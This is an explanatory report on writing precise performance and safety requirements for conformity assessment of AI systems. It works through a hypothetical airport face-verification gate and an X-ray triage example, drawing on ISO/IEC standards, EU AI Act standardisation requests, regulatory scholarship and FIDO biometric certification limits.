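# Performance and Safety Standards as Prerequisites for Conformity Assessment of AI Systems

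## What conformity assessment is and why it needs stated requirements

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets the requirements set for it. Laboratories, inspectors, auditors and certification bodies assess electrical goods, food plants, medical devices and software, and buyers and regulators rely on the results because they cannot examine every item themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent addition, and the European Union's AI Act provides for conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems. The value of such an assessment depends heavily on how the requirements are worded.

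Suppose an airport asks an assessor to certify a face-verification gate. The gate photographs a traveller, compares the photograph with the portrait in the passport, and opens if the two are similar enough. The contract's only performance requirement is that the gate be "appropriately accurate".

The gate can wrongly open for an impostor or stay shut for the passport's rightful holder. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies biometric products, defines a separate rate for each error in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The false accept rate is the proportion of transactions with a false claim of identity that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the proportion with a true claim that it rejects. The manufacturer can lower either rate by changing how similar the two pictures must be before the gate opens, but this raises the other rate. A gate that almost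 never admits an impostor may turn away one honest traveller in ten, and the assessor cannot tell from the word "accurate" whether that is acceptable.

The contract does not give a level either, and the levels set elsewhere differ. Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for Entry/Exit System* reports that the system, which records travellers' entries and exits at the EU's borders, requires a false non-match rate for faces below 1 percent at a fixed false match rate. (These rates are measured per comparison, whereas FIDO's are measured per transaction.) In revising its digital identity guidelines, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tightened its limit on false matches from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change to better technology and to alignment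 with programmes such as FIDO's. FIDO relaxed its limit on false rejects from 3 percent in a 2017 draft to 5 percent in 2020, so a gate that wrongly rejects 4 percent of travellers would fail under the draft limit but pass under the later one.

The assessor also has to know which attacks the gate must withstand. An impostor may hold up a photograph or wear a mask, which specialists call a presentation attack. FIDO has laboratories test for this separately from ordinary matching, and in 2023 it added deepfake videos to the attacks they try. An error rate averaged over all travellers can also hide a much higher rate for some group, and since 2024 FIDO has offered an optional test for such differences. The number of tries allowed matters too, because both genuine travellers and impostors get through more often with three tries than with one.

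Finally, someone has to decide what counts as part of the gate. FIDO's programme for remote identity checks covers the comparison of a selfie with the portrait on an identity document, while another programme covers whether the document is genuine. A gate could match faces flawlessly and still admit anyone with a well-made forgery. That failure counts against the gate only if the passport reader is part of it. Someone must also decide whether the gate includes the lighting and the guard who deals with rejected travellers.

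To fill these gaps, an assessor has to write the requirement before checking the gate against it. Two competent assessors could write different requirements, so one could certify the gate and the other refuse without either making a mistake.

### The basic terms

The usual vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), which two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, publish jointly as ISO/IEC 17000. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The result can be negative, so an assessor who shows that the gate fails has still completed a conformity assessment.

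The object of conformity assessment is whatever the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC's examples include products, processes, services, data, designs, claims, persons and organisations, as well as combinations of these. At the airport, the object might be the matching software, the complete gate, the manufacturer's development process or the training of the guards. A good result for one of these provides little evidence about the others.

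ISO/IEC define a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". It may appear in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification, and it may be detailed or general. A stated requirement that a system be "appropriately accurate" therefore meets the definition. Under the same vocabulary, an inspector may judge conformity with general requirements "on the basis of professional judgement". Conformity with a vague requirement can thus be assessed, but the verdict depends on who gives it. This is tolerable where inspectors share long experience of a familiar object, and much less so where the object is new.

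The names of the activities are easy to mix up. A laboratory *tests* an object by following a set procedure to determine some characteristic, such as a false reject rate. An inspector *inspects* an object by examining it and determining whether it conforms, with or without measurements. An auditor *audits* an object, often an organisation's management system, by gathering information about it and evaluating objectively how far it fulfils predefined requirements. A certification body *certifies* an object by issuing a statement, as an independent party, that the object has fulfilled the requirements. An accreditation body *accredits* an assessment body by formally attesting that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

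Accreditation therefore covers the assessor, not the gate. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, describes five levels. Level 5 contains the object being assessed and the requirements on it. Levels 2 to 4 contain the rules for those who assess it, with separate standards for testing laboratories, inspection bodies and product certifiers. Level 1 contains the rules for accreditation bodies. This system gives good grounds for trusting that a laboratory measures properly, but it cannot supply a limit missing from level 5, so accreditation would not help a laboratory interpret the airport's contract.

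In ISO/IEC's terms, an assessment proceeds through selection, determination, review, decision, attestation and surveillance. For the gate, the assessor would select a specimen and a group of test subjects, determine the error rates, review whether the evidence is adequate, decide, issue a statement, and later check whether the statement still holds. The vague requirement causes problems well before the decision, because the assessor cannot choose test subjects without knowing which travellers it covers, or choose what to measure without knowing which errors count.

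### Who does the assessing

Assessors also differ in their relation to the object. In first-party assessment, the provider assesses the object. A consultant whom the manufacturer hires and controls still counts as first-party. In second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as when an airport checks a product it has bought. ISO/IEC also counts regulators who apply consumer protection laws as second-party assessors. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

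The resulting statement is called a *declaration* when a provider attests to the conformity of its own gate, and a *certification* when a third party does so; the vocabulary has no word for a purchaser's statement. Moving from declaration to certification removes an obvious conflict of interest but does not make the requirement clearer, although people often assume that this step makes an assessment rigorous. An independent assessor who is free to interpret "appropriately" has more power than most legislators would knowingly grant.

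### Law, standard, scheme and certificate

Discussions of AI assurance tend to conflate laws and standards. A law binds the people it applies to and carries consequences for those who break it. A standard is a document that sets out requirements or methods, usually written by a committee of interested parties. Adopting it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), an article on the regulation of advanced AI, describes legislation, regulation and voluntary standards as layers, each more specific than the one above it. Under this approach, legislation would require an AI system to be accurate, and a standard would specify how accurate it must be.

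The article allows for exceptions, and face verification at the EU's borders is one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019), a legal act, sets the limits for the Entry/Exit System. Its annex contains performance values for biometric accuracy and rules for monitoring them. Precise requirements often come from standards committees, but they can also come from legal acts.

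A conformity assessment scheme is a set of rules that, in ISO/IEC's terms, describes the objects of assessment, identifies the requirements and provides the methodology for checking them. FIDO's programme is one example. FIDO draws its test methods largely from ISO/IEC standards, adds its own limits, accredits the laboratories that do the testing, and issues the certification.

A guideline can be published some time before a certification scheme has criteria for assessing compliance with it. NIST's current guideline on authentication, *NIST SP 800-63B-4* by Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues (2025), came out in July 2025. The Kantara Initiative, which runs a certification programme for NIST's identity guidelines, published its assessment criteria for that volume only about a year later, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST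 revision*. In the meantime, a company could follow the guideline, but Kantara's assessors had no published criteria for certifying that it did.

The certificate is issued at the end of the assessment. It covers a particular object within a stated scope, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC note that the assurance it conveys is not by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. A sound certificate can also be irrelevant to a particular use. For example, an airport would learn little about a gate with its own camera and lights from a certificate for software that compares selfies with identity cards.

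### Three ways to write a requirement

Anyone repairing the airport's contract must choose what kind of requirement to write. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese has studied this choice for over two decades with several co-authors, mostly in environmental and safety regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) begin by observing that a regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output appears.

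A rule aimed at the acting stage prescribes a design or a technology. The contract might require a particular depth-sensing camera and a minimum level of light. An inspector can check this in an afternoon, but the rule does not directly limit how many impostors get through, and it gives the manufacturer no reason to look for a better camera.

A performance requirement prescribes a result and leaves the means to the firm. For example, the contract might allow the gate to reject at most 1 percent of rightful passport holders. A laboratory can test this if somebody has also settled the questions about travellers, attempts and attacks. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), a synthesis of a workshop with officials from a dozen US agencies, distinguishes loose from tight performance requirements. In its example, a loose rule requires a railway to keep trackside plants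 from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and a tight one requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. "Appropriately accurate" is a loose requirement. Most loose requirements call for a qualitative judgement by the regulator, while many tight ones need only a measurement.

Coglianese and colleagues observe that a narrowly drawn performance requirement can leave a firm almost as little freedom as a prescribed design. They also report that nobody can directly measure performance in preventing rare catastrophes, so the assessor has to rely on predictions. In a later article, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese writes that performance-based rules are popular, but the reasons for preferring them remain "largely theoretical and conjectural".

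A rule aimed at the planning stage sets out how the firm must manage the problem. The best-known example is in food safety, where the US Department of Agriculture has since 1996 required meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards in their production, find the points where they can control them, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, correct deviations and keep records. An equivalent rule for the gate would require the manufacturer to analyse how the gate could fail, set its own error limits and show that it keeps to them. An auditor would read the analysis and the records.

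A pass under such a rule can mean very different things. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires firms using large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up a plan to reduce them and have a state-authorised planner certify it. The law does not require the firms to carry out the plan. Rules of this kind can still work. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with such planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food-safety rules took effect.

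Coglianese and Lazer offer a rough guide to choosing among three kinds of requirement. Prescribed designs suit an industry whose firms work in similar ways with stable technology. Performance requirements suit problems where the government can measure the output at reasonable cost. The case for management requirements is strongest where firms differ widely and the output is hard to measure, because the firms know far more than the regulator about what could go wrong.

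Coglianese and Crum think that the uses of AI as a whole are too varied, and change too fast, for uniform designs or performance tests. They make an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks, and say that an AI-assisted car brake can reasonably be given the same test as any other brake. The airport's gate looks like another such case, but a general-purpose language model does not.

Someone still has to state a management requirement. Coglianese and Lazer mention the ambiguity over what counts as good management, and an auditor who must confirm that a developer has managed its risks "appropriately" is no better off than the assessor at the gate.

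These difficulties are the reason for the claim that performance and safety standards for AI must be written before AI systems can be certified. On this view, an assessor can demonstrate conformity only to requirements that have already been stated precisely enough to check.

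## What a standard must state so that conformity can be assessed

ISO/IEC 17007, *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment*, is meant for anyone in the airport's position. Its second edition came out in February 2026. A normative document lays down rules, and can be a standard, a technical specification, a code of practice or a regulation, for example. The guidance's intended users include purchasers, regulators, scheme owners and insurers, so it applies to a contract for airport gates as well as to an international standard.

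### Three kinds of provision

In the new edition, ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of provision. Some state requirements for the object being assessed, such as a limit on how many rightful passport holders a passport gate may reject. Others give the method for a single assessment activity, such as how a laboratory recruits volunteers, photographs them and counts the rejections. The rest are rules for the assessment as a whole, covering which laboratories may do the test, what appears on the certificate and when the certifier must check the gate again.

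The limit differs from the method in who must comply with it, since the manufacturer has to meet the limit and the laboratory has to follow the method.

In the first edition, from 2009, ISO/IEC made only a two-way division. It allowed sampling and test methods to appear with the requirements for the object, and asked drafters to put everything else about assessment in separate documents. The finer division is useful for AI because test methods may need revision more often than limits do. For example, ways of fooling a face-matching system change faster than views on how many impostors it may accept. A committee that keeps its test methods in their own document can revise them without having to debate the limits again.

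### Five principles

The guide is based on five principles. Four have kept their titles since 2009, and the fifth, on separation, now covers all three kinds of provision. The reasons below are those ISO/IEC gave in the first edition.

*Separation* means keeping requirements for the object apart from provisions for assessing it. Drafters then think harder about each, and people who have no interest in certification can still use the requirements. An airport buying a gate can copy the limits into its contract, and a regulator can adopt the same limits but prescribe its own inspections.

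*Neutrality* means that the manufacturer, the purchaser and an independent body should all be able to check the requirement. Whoever uses the standard decides which of them does the checking. For example, one regulator may accept a supplier's declaration while another requires independent certification. A clause requiring the gate to work "to the satisfaction of the head of airport security" breaks this principle because only that person could assess conformity.

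Under the *functional approach*, drafters of documents about assessment should consider every function from selection to surveillance, including how each connects to the next. ISO/IEC expect this to make the result more credible and practice more similar across countries, which helps countries accept one another's results.

*Comparability* is the most relevant to the airport's problem. ISO/IEC ask for requirements clear and detailed enough that results will be "comparable and reproducible". This means that gates different manufacturers build to the same requirement should fulfil it to a similar degree, and that different assessors of the same gate should reach comparable results. A requirement that gates be "appropriately accurate" is not clear or detailed enough to ensure either.

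Finally, *good practice* means drawing on the existing international standards for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. The designers of an AI scheme then do not have to write their own rules on laboratory impartiality and can spend their time on what is new. These standards also represent an international consensus, and using them helps to avoid technical barriers to trade.

In the first edition, ISO/IEC also recommend stating results together with limiting values, tolerances and the method of determining them. They warn about references to other documents. By convention, an undated reference means the latest version, so another committee can change the requirement without any decision by the original document's drafters.

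### Only what somebody can verify

The rules for writing ISO and IEC standards are stricter than the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which accepts very general requirements. Part 2 of the *ISO/IEC Directives* (2021) defines a requirement as "objectively verifiable criteria" that a user must meet without deviation to claim conformance. Committees may include only requirements that somebody can verify. The *Directives* ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective, and "appropriately accurate" has the same construction.

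A committee may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime if it knows of no test that could verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute for such a test.

A committee that cannot find a test for some property has to leave it out, even if it matters more than everything the committee can measure. ISO/IEC tell drafters to take care that performance requirements do not omit important features by accident, which addresses only part of this problem. The omission probably matters little for a face-verification gate. But if an AI system must behave well for years, in situations that nobody has listed, the buyer may care most about long-run reliability, and a certificate based on such a standard would not cover it.

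Exhaustive performance requirements are impractical for most complex products, so the *Directives* allow a standard to require a list of performance data from the supplier instead. The standard can then specify how to measure and state each value. ISO/IEC do not accept this alternative for health and safety requirements.

### What the European Commission asks of AI standards

The European Commission makes similar demands of the standards meant to support the AI Act. In Annex II of its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), it asks CEN and CENELEC for technical specifications of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where applicable, the standards must include methods for verification, validation and testing, "objectively verifiable criteria", and practicable ways to assess compliance.

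The phrase "where applicable" gives a committee considerable discretion. So does the permission to write specifications that are "process-based or methodology-based", although the preamble to the same decision describes harmonised standards as performance-based. A committee could arguably meet this part of the request with a standard that explains how a provider should choose a limit without setting one.

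The European Commission requires every standard to include an annex, Annex Z, that links its clauses and sub-clauses to the provisions of the AI Act they aim to cover. Readers must be able to see which clauses they need for compliance with the Act and which are extra. If a standard covers the relevant requirements only partly, Annex Z must list what is missing. Without these links, nobody could tell how much of the Act a system satisfies by meeting the standard.

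Drafters should avoid a standard that relies on a second standard that relies on a third. Where they cannot, the whole chain must be clear and specific. They may not claim that a clause covers legal requirements if it only refers to another document that addresses them. All the standards must also use the same terms, and the Act's definitions prevail over any that differ. The gap analysis in CEN and CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence* has a separate part on this problem, covering differing definitions and the difficulty of making terms usable in an assessment.

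The European Commission defines accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and treats "statistical accuracy" as only one of several possible measures of it. If 10 of every 10,000 people who approach the airport gate are impostors, a gate that opens for everybody makes the right decision 9,990 times. Its statistical accuracy is 99.9 percent, even though it stops no impostors.

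The standards must ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy" and require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their own metrics and levels. They must also define metrics and levels for particular kinds of system "where justified". Requiring providers to declare their own levels resembles the list of performance data in the ISO/IEC *Directives*. An assessor can check whether the declared figure is true, but if the standard sets no minimum level, the assessor has no basis for finding the figure too low. That is acceptable for the speed of a printer but harder to defend for systems that legislators classed as high-risk because they can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

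The request treats conformity assessment as a separate subject, which follows the principle of separation. The procedures must work both for providers who assess themselves and for outside assessors, which follows the principle of neutrality. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, CEN and CENELEC's draft on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, gives assessment procedures and maps them to the phases of an AI system's life.

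### The draft guide to assessment schemes for AI

ISO and IEC are also writing ISO/IEC 42007, international guidance on assessment schemes for AI systems. According to the proposal, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), certifiers already check organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but no international guidance covers schemes that assess the AI system itself. A draft for public comment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), came out in August 2026, and the comment period in Germany closed on 3 November. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027. The guide will supplement ISO/IEC 17067, the general guide to assessment schemes, which ISO and IEC are also revising.

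The proposal came with a working draft from June 2024. Many of its clauses were placeholders and the text has since moved through several stages, but it shows where the drafters expected AI to cause problems. ISO/IEC wanted each scheme to identify "clearly and unambiguously" which system it covers. This means specifying the system's objectives and intended use, the life cycle stages under assessment, any components assessed separately, the system's inputs, its outputs and how people use them, and the properties to be judged. The intended use may also take account of users such as children or state where the system should not operate.

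The draft lists 25 candidate properties, from accuracy and availability to truthfulness and verifiability. Some early commenters objected that assessing all of them would take too long. The drafters replied that scheme owners would choose a few, and added a condition in keeping with the *Directives*. If nobody can describe a property in a way that yields specified requirements, it will probably be dropped from the list, "because conformity assessment will not be possible". An annex was to give each property a description, common controls, assessment methods and reference standards, but all of those columns were still blank in June 2024.

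The drafters had more difficulty deciding how far software updates can change a certified system before it needs reassessment. Their note on the question begins, "Not sure how to tackle this", and supposes that it is a matter of degree. They considered telling each scheme owner to decide. The draft is more definite about certificates, and suggests that each one should identify the system uniquely, give the publication dates of the requirements, state the intended uses and, where relevant, the excluded ones, and show when it expires or when the next assessment is due.

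ISO/IEC 42007, even when finished, will apparently not standardise how to describe an AI system as an object of assessment. A newer proposal, ISO/IEC 26741, would fill this gap. According to the proposal, current descriptions vary in structure, terminology and detail, which makes it hard to plan assessments and compare their outcomes. Voting on whether to start the project closed in July 2026, according to the project's entry in a standards catalogue, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*.

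### A checklist, applied to the gate

These sources overlap considerably, and together they suggest nine things that a requirement for an AI system should specify. None of the sources contains the checklist below in this form. The right-hand column replaces "appropriately accurate" in the airport's contract. Its figures are invented, and another airport could reasonably choose different ones.

| Item | What the contract would state |
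|---|---|
| Object and version | The complete gate: camera, lights, passport reader, and release 4.2 of the matching software at its delivered similarity threshold. The guard is not part of it. |
| Intended use and operating conditions | Travellers aged 12 or over with an electronic passport, one at a time and without help, indoors, with 200 to 1,000 lux of light on the face. |
| Property | The gate opens for the rightful holder of a genuine passport and stays shut for anyone else, including a person who uses a photograph, a screen or a mask. |
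| Measure | False reject rate and false accept rate per transaction of up to three tries. A traveller whose face the camera cannot capture counts as rejected. For attacks, the share that succeed, separately for each type. |
| Test method and data | A written procedure using 4,000 volunteers whose images the manufacturer has never held, at least 500 of them in each listed group by age, sex and skin tone, with passports up to ten years old. A second procedure covers attacks. |
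| Acceptance limit | False rejects: 1 percent overall and 2 percent in any group. False accepts: 1 in 10,000. Successful attacks: 5 percent for each type. |
| Decision rule | The gate passes if, for every rate, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is no higher than the limit. |
| Evidence to keep | The test plan, images and similarity scores, every excluded transaction with the reason, and a digital fingerprint of the tested software, until five years after the certificate ends. |
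| Changes that require reassessment | A new matching model, threshold, camera or lighting. A change to the wording on the screen does not count. |

If the contract omits the version, the certificate applies only to a product name. The manufacturer may replace the matching model a month later under the same name, leaving the airport running untested software. The contract should also state the matching threshold, because the test results no longer apply if an operator lowers it to shorten the queue on a busy morning.

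Operating conditions matter because a gate's error rate depends on where it is used. A laboratory with even lighting might measure a false reject rate of 0.4 percent, while the same gate beside a glass wall in the evening sun might wrongly turn away one traveller in twelve. Both figures are correct, so unless the contract names the conditions, the manufacturer can rely on the first and the airport on the second.

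If a standard doesn't state the property to be tested, an assessor is likely to test whatever is easiest. For a system that checks travellers' identities, that would mean testing it with honest travellers and with impostors who make no effort to look like someone else, but never with an impostor holding up a mask.

If a standard defines a measure vaguely, the manufacturer can choose which figure to report. Suppose a gate rejects 10 percent of genuine travellers on a single try. The rejection rate for a transaction of three tries lies somewhere between that figure and 0.1 percent, the rate if each try were independent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). The tries are not independent because a traveller with thick glasses, for example, is still wearing them the second time. An unscrupulous tester can lower the reported rate further by leaving out the travellers whom the camera never managed to capture,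 even though these are the gate's worst failures.

Even if a standard specifies all of this, two laboratories may get different results if each chooses its own test data. One might recruit young office workers with new passports, while the other recruits a cross-section of travellers whose passport photos are nine years old. A third might download a public set of face images that the manufacturer used to train the software, in which case the test would mostly measure how well the software had memorised those images.

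If the standard states no limit, the laboratory can report a valid measurement, say 3 percent, but cannot determine whether the gates conform. The airport would then have to choose a limit after seeing the result, and quite possibly after paying for the gates.

The decision rule is the easiest item to overlook. Suppose the gate rejects 36 of the 4,000 volunteers. That is 0.9 percent, which is below the limit, but another 4,000 volunteers might well have produced 44 rejections, which would exceed it. One certifier passes the gate on the measured figure, while another, who requires a margin for chance, fails it on the same data.

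If somebody disputes the result, a laboratory that kept only its final percentages cannot show whether it left out awkward transactions, and nobody can recalculate the rates. The provider of a high-risk system may need to keep far more evidence than that. Under the AI Act as *Artificial Intelligence* quotes it, a notified body (an assessment body that an EU member state has designated for third-party assessment) may ask the provider for further evidence or tests, and may examine the training, validation and testing data where relevant. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own, and as a last resort it can obtain the trained model.

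If the contract does not list which changes void the certificate, it could be read to mean that every change does, and the airport will put off installing a security fix to keep the certificate. Or it could mean that no change does, and the certificate will stay valid even after the gate has changed so much that the test results no longer apply.

### Whether so much detail freezes technology

The nine items of detail need not tie everyone to the technology available when they were written. ISO/IEC advise expressing requirements as performance whenever possible. For example, instead of demanding that a table have four wooden legs, a standard can set tests of stability and strength, which a three-legged steel table may pass. The gate's contract likewise limits errors, so a manufacturer may change the entire method of comparing faces, submit the new version and pass the same test.

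The reply is right about design but does not fully answer the objection. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead's point about narrow performance requirements applies here, because a test can constrain a product as tightly as a drawing. A gate that compared fingerprints might serve the airport better, but a procedure built around portraits and masks could not assess it. Test methods also become outdated. If the contract listed only photographs and masks, a gate that a deepfake video could open would still pass. ISO/IEC also concede that performance tests can become "complicated, costly and lengthy", which is likely to burden small firms more than large ones.

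The heaviest burden in AI assessment is reassessment. A developer who improves a model every month cannot recruit 4,000 volunteers each time, and may withhold a better model because only the old one is certified. The contract can reduce this burden by letting the laboratory run stored images through the new release when only the matching software has changed, and requiring new volunteers only when the camera changes. Reusing images costs little, but the laboratory cannot do it indefinitely, because a developer who sees the results each time will gradually fit the software to those faces.

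Standards lag behind research partly by design. The European Commission wants its AI standards to reflect the state of the art, but defines this as accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. A standard written to this definition will trail the best laboratories. Drafters can limit the delay by revising test methods separately from limits, as the three kinds of provision allow, and by dating their references so that each revision takes effect when someone decides it should.

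To address this objection, requirements should be written as results, with a plan for revising them. Going back to "appropriately accurate" would leave manufacturers free to innovate, but they would have to guess what the assessor will accept.

For some systems, nobody can fill in the rows for measure and test method. The *Directives* allow for this in older technologies such as pressure vessels, which may need an inspection of the manufacturing process as well as tests on the finished product. *Artificial Intelligence* recounts that, under the EU's former medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to have their whole quality system assessed, reasoning that nobody can test software exhaustively. A standard for an AI system with thousands of uses may likewise have to set requirements for the developer's working methods where it cannot specify a test.

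## Performance requirements: measures, limits and decision rules

The AI Act defines performance as the "ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging, uses the same definition. A laboratory cannot measure this ability directly, so whoever writes a performance requirement has to choose a measure to represent it, set a limit, and decide how much to allow for chance.

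As the example of the airport gate that opens for everybody showed, a system can have high statistical accuracy but lack the capability that the European Commission means by accuracy. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates for each class, reveals this problem. The gate treats 100 percent of honest travellers correctly and 0 percent of impostors, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as random guessing. But every such measure involves a judgement about which errors matter. Balanced accuracy gives the same weight to admitting 1 percent of impostors as to turning away 1 percent of honest travellers, which few airports would accept.

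### The same score, different verdicts

Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts chest X-rays into urgent and non-urgent. The contract requires the software to sort at least 95 percent correctly on a test set in which half the images are urgent. One laboratory tests it on 100 images and it gets 97 right. Another tests it on 1,000 images and it gets 970 right, so both laboratories measure 97 percent.

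A different draw of images would have produced a somewhat different score, so each result is compatible with a range of true accuracies. Statisticians express this with a confidence bound. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the true accuracy at which the software would do this well, or better, in only 5 percent of tests. For 3 errors in 100 images, the laboratory looks for the error rate *q* at which the chance of 3 errors or fewer is 5 percent:

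(1 − q)^100 + 100q(1 − q)^99 + 4,950q²(1 − q)^98 + 161,700q³(1 − q)^97 = 0.05

The solution is an error rate of about 7.6 percent, which puts the lower bound on accuracy at 92.4 percent. The same calculation for 30 errors in 1,000 images gives a lower bound of about 96 percent. Based on the small test, the software's accuracy may well be below 95 percent, but the large test makes this unlikely.

The decision rule determines what the laboratory does about that. The table applies three possible rules to these results and to a worse one, 93 of 100, whose upper bound is about 96.7 percent.

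| Decision rule | 93 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 970 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if the measured score is at least 95% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Pass if the lower bound is at least 95% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Fail only if the upper bound is below 95% | Pass | Pass | Pass |

When the result is uncertain, requiring the lower bound to reach the limit favors the hospital, while failing the software only if the upper bound is below the limit favors the provider. Using the measured score alone appears neutral, but it passes a fair number of products that fall short of the limit when the test is small. If the limit is 95 percent, software that has a true accuracy of 93 percent has a 29 percent chance of passing a test of 100 images, but less than a 1 percent chance with 1,000 images.

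The strict rule can fail good products, mainly when the test is small. On a test of 100 images, the software may make at most one error, so a product whose true accuracy is 97 percent would pass only 19 percent of the time. On 1,000 images it may make up to 38 errors, and the same product would pass about 94 percent of the time. A provider who is confident in its software can pay for a larger test.

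ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares conformity to document its decision rule and consider the risk of a wrong verdict. It does not prescribe a single rule. If the performance standard does not specify one either, the customer and the laboratory agree on one, so two certificates for the same limit may be based on different rules and mean different things.

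Confidence bounds cover only chance variation in which images are sampled. Their calculation treats the reference answers as correct. If the hospital's radiologists mislabelled 3 images in every 100, flawless software would score 97 percent however many images the laboratory used. Measurement uncertainty includes errors of this kind as well as sampling variation.

### How many trials without an error

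The hospital may also want the software to dismiss a collapsed lung as non-urgent in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The simplest evidence is a run of cases with no such mistake. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the run must be long enough that this chance is at most 5 percent:

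(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

(The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative.) For *p* = 0.01 this is 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.07, so the laboratory needs 299 cases of collapsed lung with no errors. If it finds one error, it needs 473 cases in total. For small error rates the formula is close to n = 3/p, known as the rule of three. Demonstrating an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. For much rarer failures, testing alone becomes impractical, and safety requirements have to rest on other evidence as well.

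This calculation assumes that the test results are independent. Suppose the 1,000 X-rays in the larger test came from only 100 patients, ten from each. If the software misreads one image of a patient with an unusual spine, it will probably misread the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same patient. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 images carry about as much information as 1,000 / 5.5, or 182, independent ones. The lower bound falls to about 94 percent, so software that had passed under the strict rule now fails. Developers of language models have the same problem when they pad a test with rewordings of the same question.

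### How biometric testing settles these choices

Biometrics is one of the few areas of AI where committees have worked through most of these choices. The ISO/IEC 19795 series gives methods for measuring error rates. According to iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1*, the first part covers error rate definitions, test subject selection and sample sizes, but not deliberate attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers testing with attacks that use, for example, masks or photographs.

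The FIDO Alliance adds the limits. It certifies biometric components of devices, such as fingerprint readers, at four "BioLevels" and face verification for remote identity checks at two levels. The FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of its requirements, from January 2025, as the active version.

| Level | People in the matching test | False accepts | False rejects | Successful attacks, for each type |
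|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device, BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Device, BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| Device, BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Device, BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Remote check, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Remote check, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7% against a photographed document, 5% against a digital portrait | 7% |

FIDO also sets the decision rule. For false accepts and false rejects, the upper end of an 80 percent confidence interval must lie below the limit. This requires a smaller margin than the 95 percent interval in the airport's contract would. For attacks, FIDO compares the measured rate directly with the limit. It expects manufacturers to aim well below every limit so that they do not fail the test by chance.

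A test with 25 people can support an error rate of 1 percent because the laboratory compares people's stored samples with other people's references, which gives 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. The formula for error-free trials requires 299. Similarly, 245 people make 29,890 pairs, just short of the 29,956 trials required for 1 in 10,000. For the 100-person test, FIDO uses a "rule of 1.51" instead of the rule of three. With 4,950 pairs, 1.51 / 4,950 is slightly below the limit of 1 in 3,000, but the smaller numerator corresponds to a confidence of about 78 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the same error-free test would support a rate of only about 1 in 1,650.

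These pairs are not independent because each of the 25 people appears in 24 of them. One person with a very ordinary face could cause several false accepts. FIDO therefore has laboratories use bootstrapping: they draw many random samples from the results and recalculate the rate for each one to see how much it varies.

The same arithmetic helps resolve a contradiction in FIDO's document. The table of criteria sets the false accept limit at 0.01 percent for BioLevel 1+ and 1 percent for BioLevel 2, but the clause that explains the limits reverses them. An assessor who read only the clause would demand a rate of 1 in 10,000 at BioLevel 2, where a test with 25 people could not support that rate even if it produced no errors. The table is presumably what FIDO intended, but the slip shows that even a mature, much-revised standard can misstate a precise requirement.

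For the levels tested with 25 people, FIDO combines third-party and first-party evidence. In addition to the laboratory's test, the manufacturer must attest to a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and support this with its own data. The laboratory checks the manufacturer's report and compares the claimed rate with its independent result. It rejects the claim if the average of the bootstrapped rates is higher than the claimed rate, and a single false accept would be enough to cause this in such a small test.

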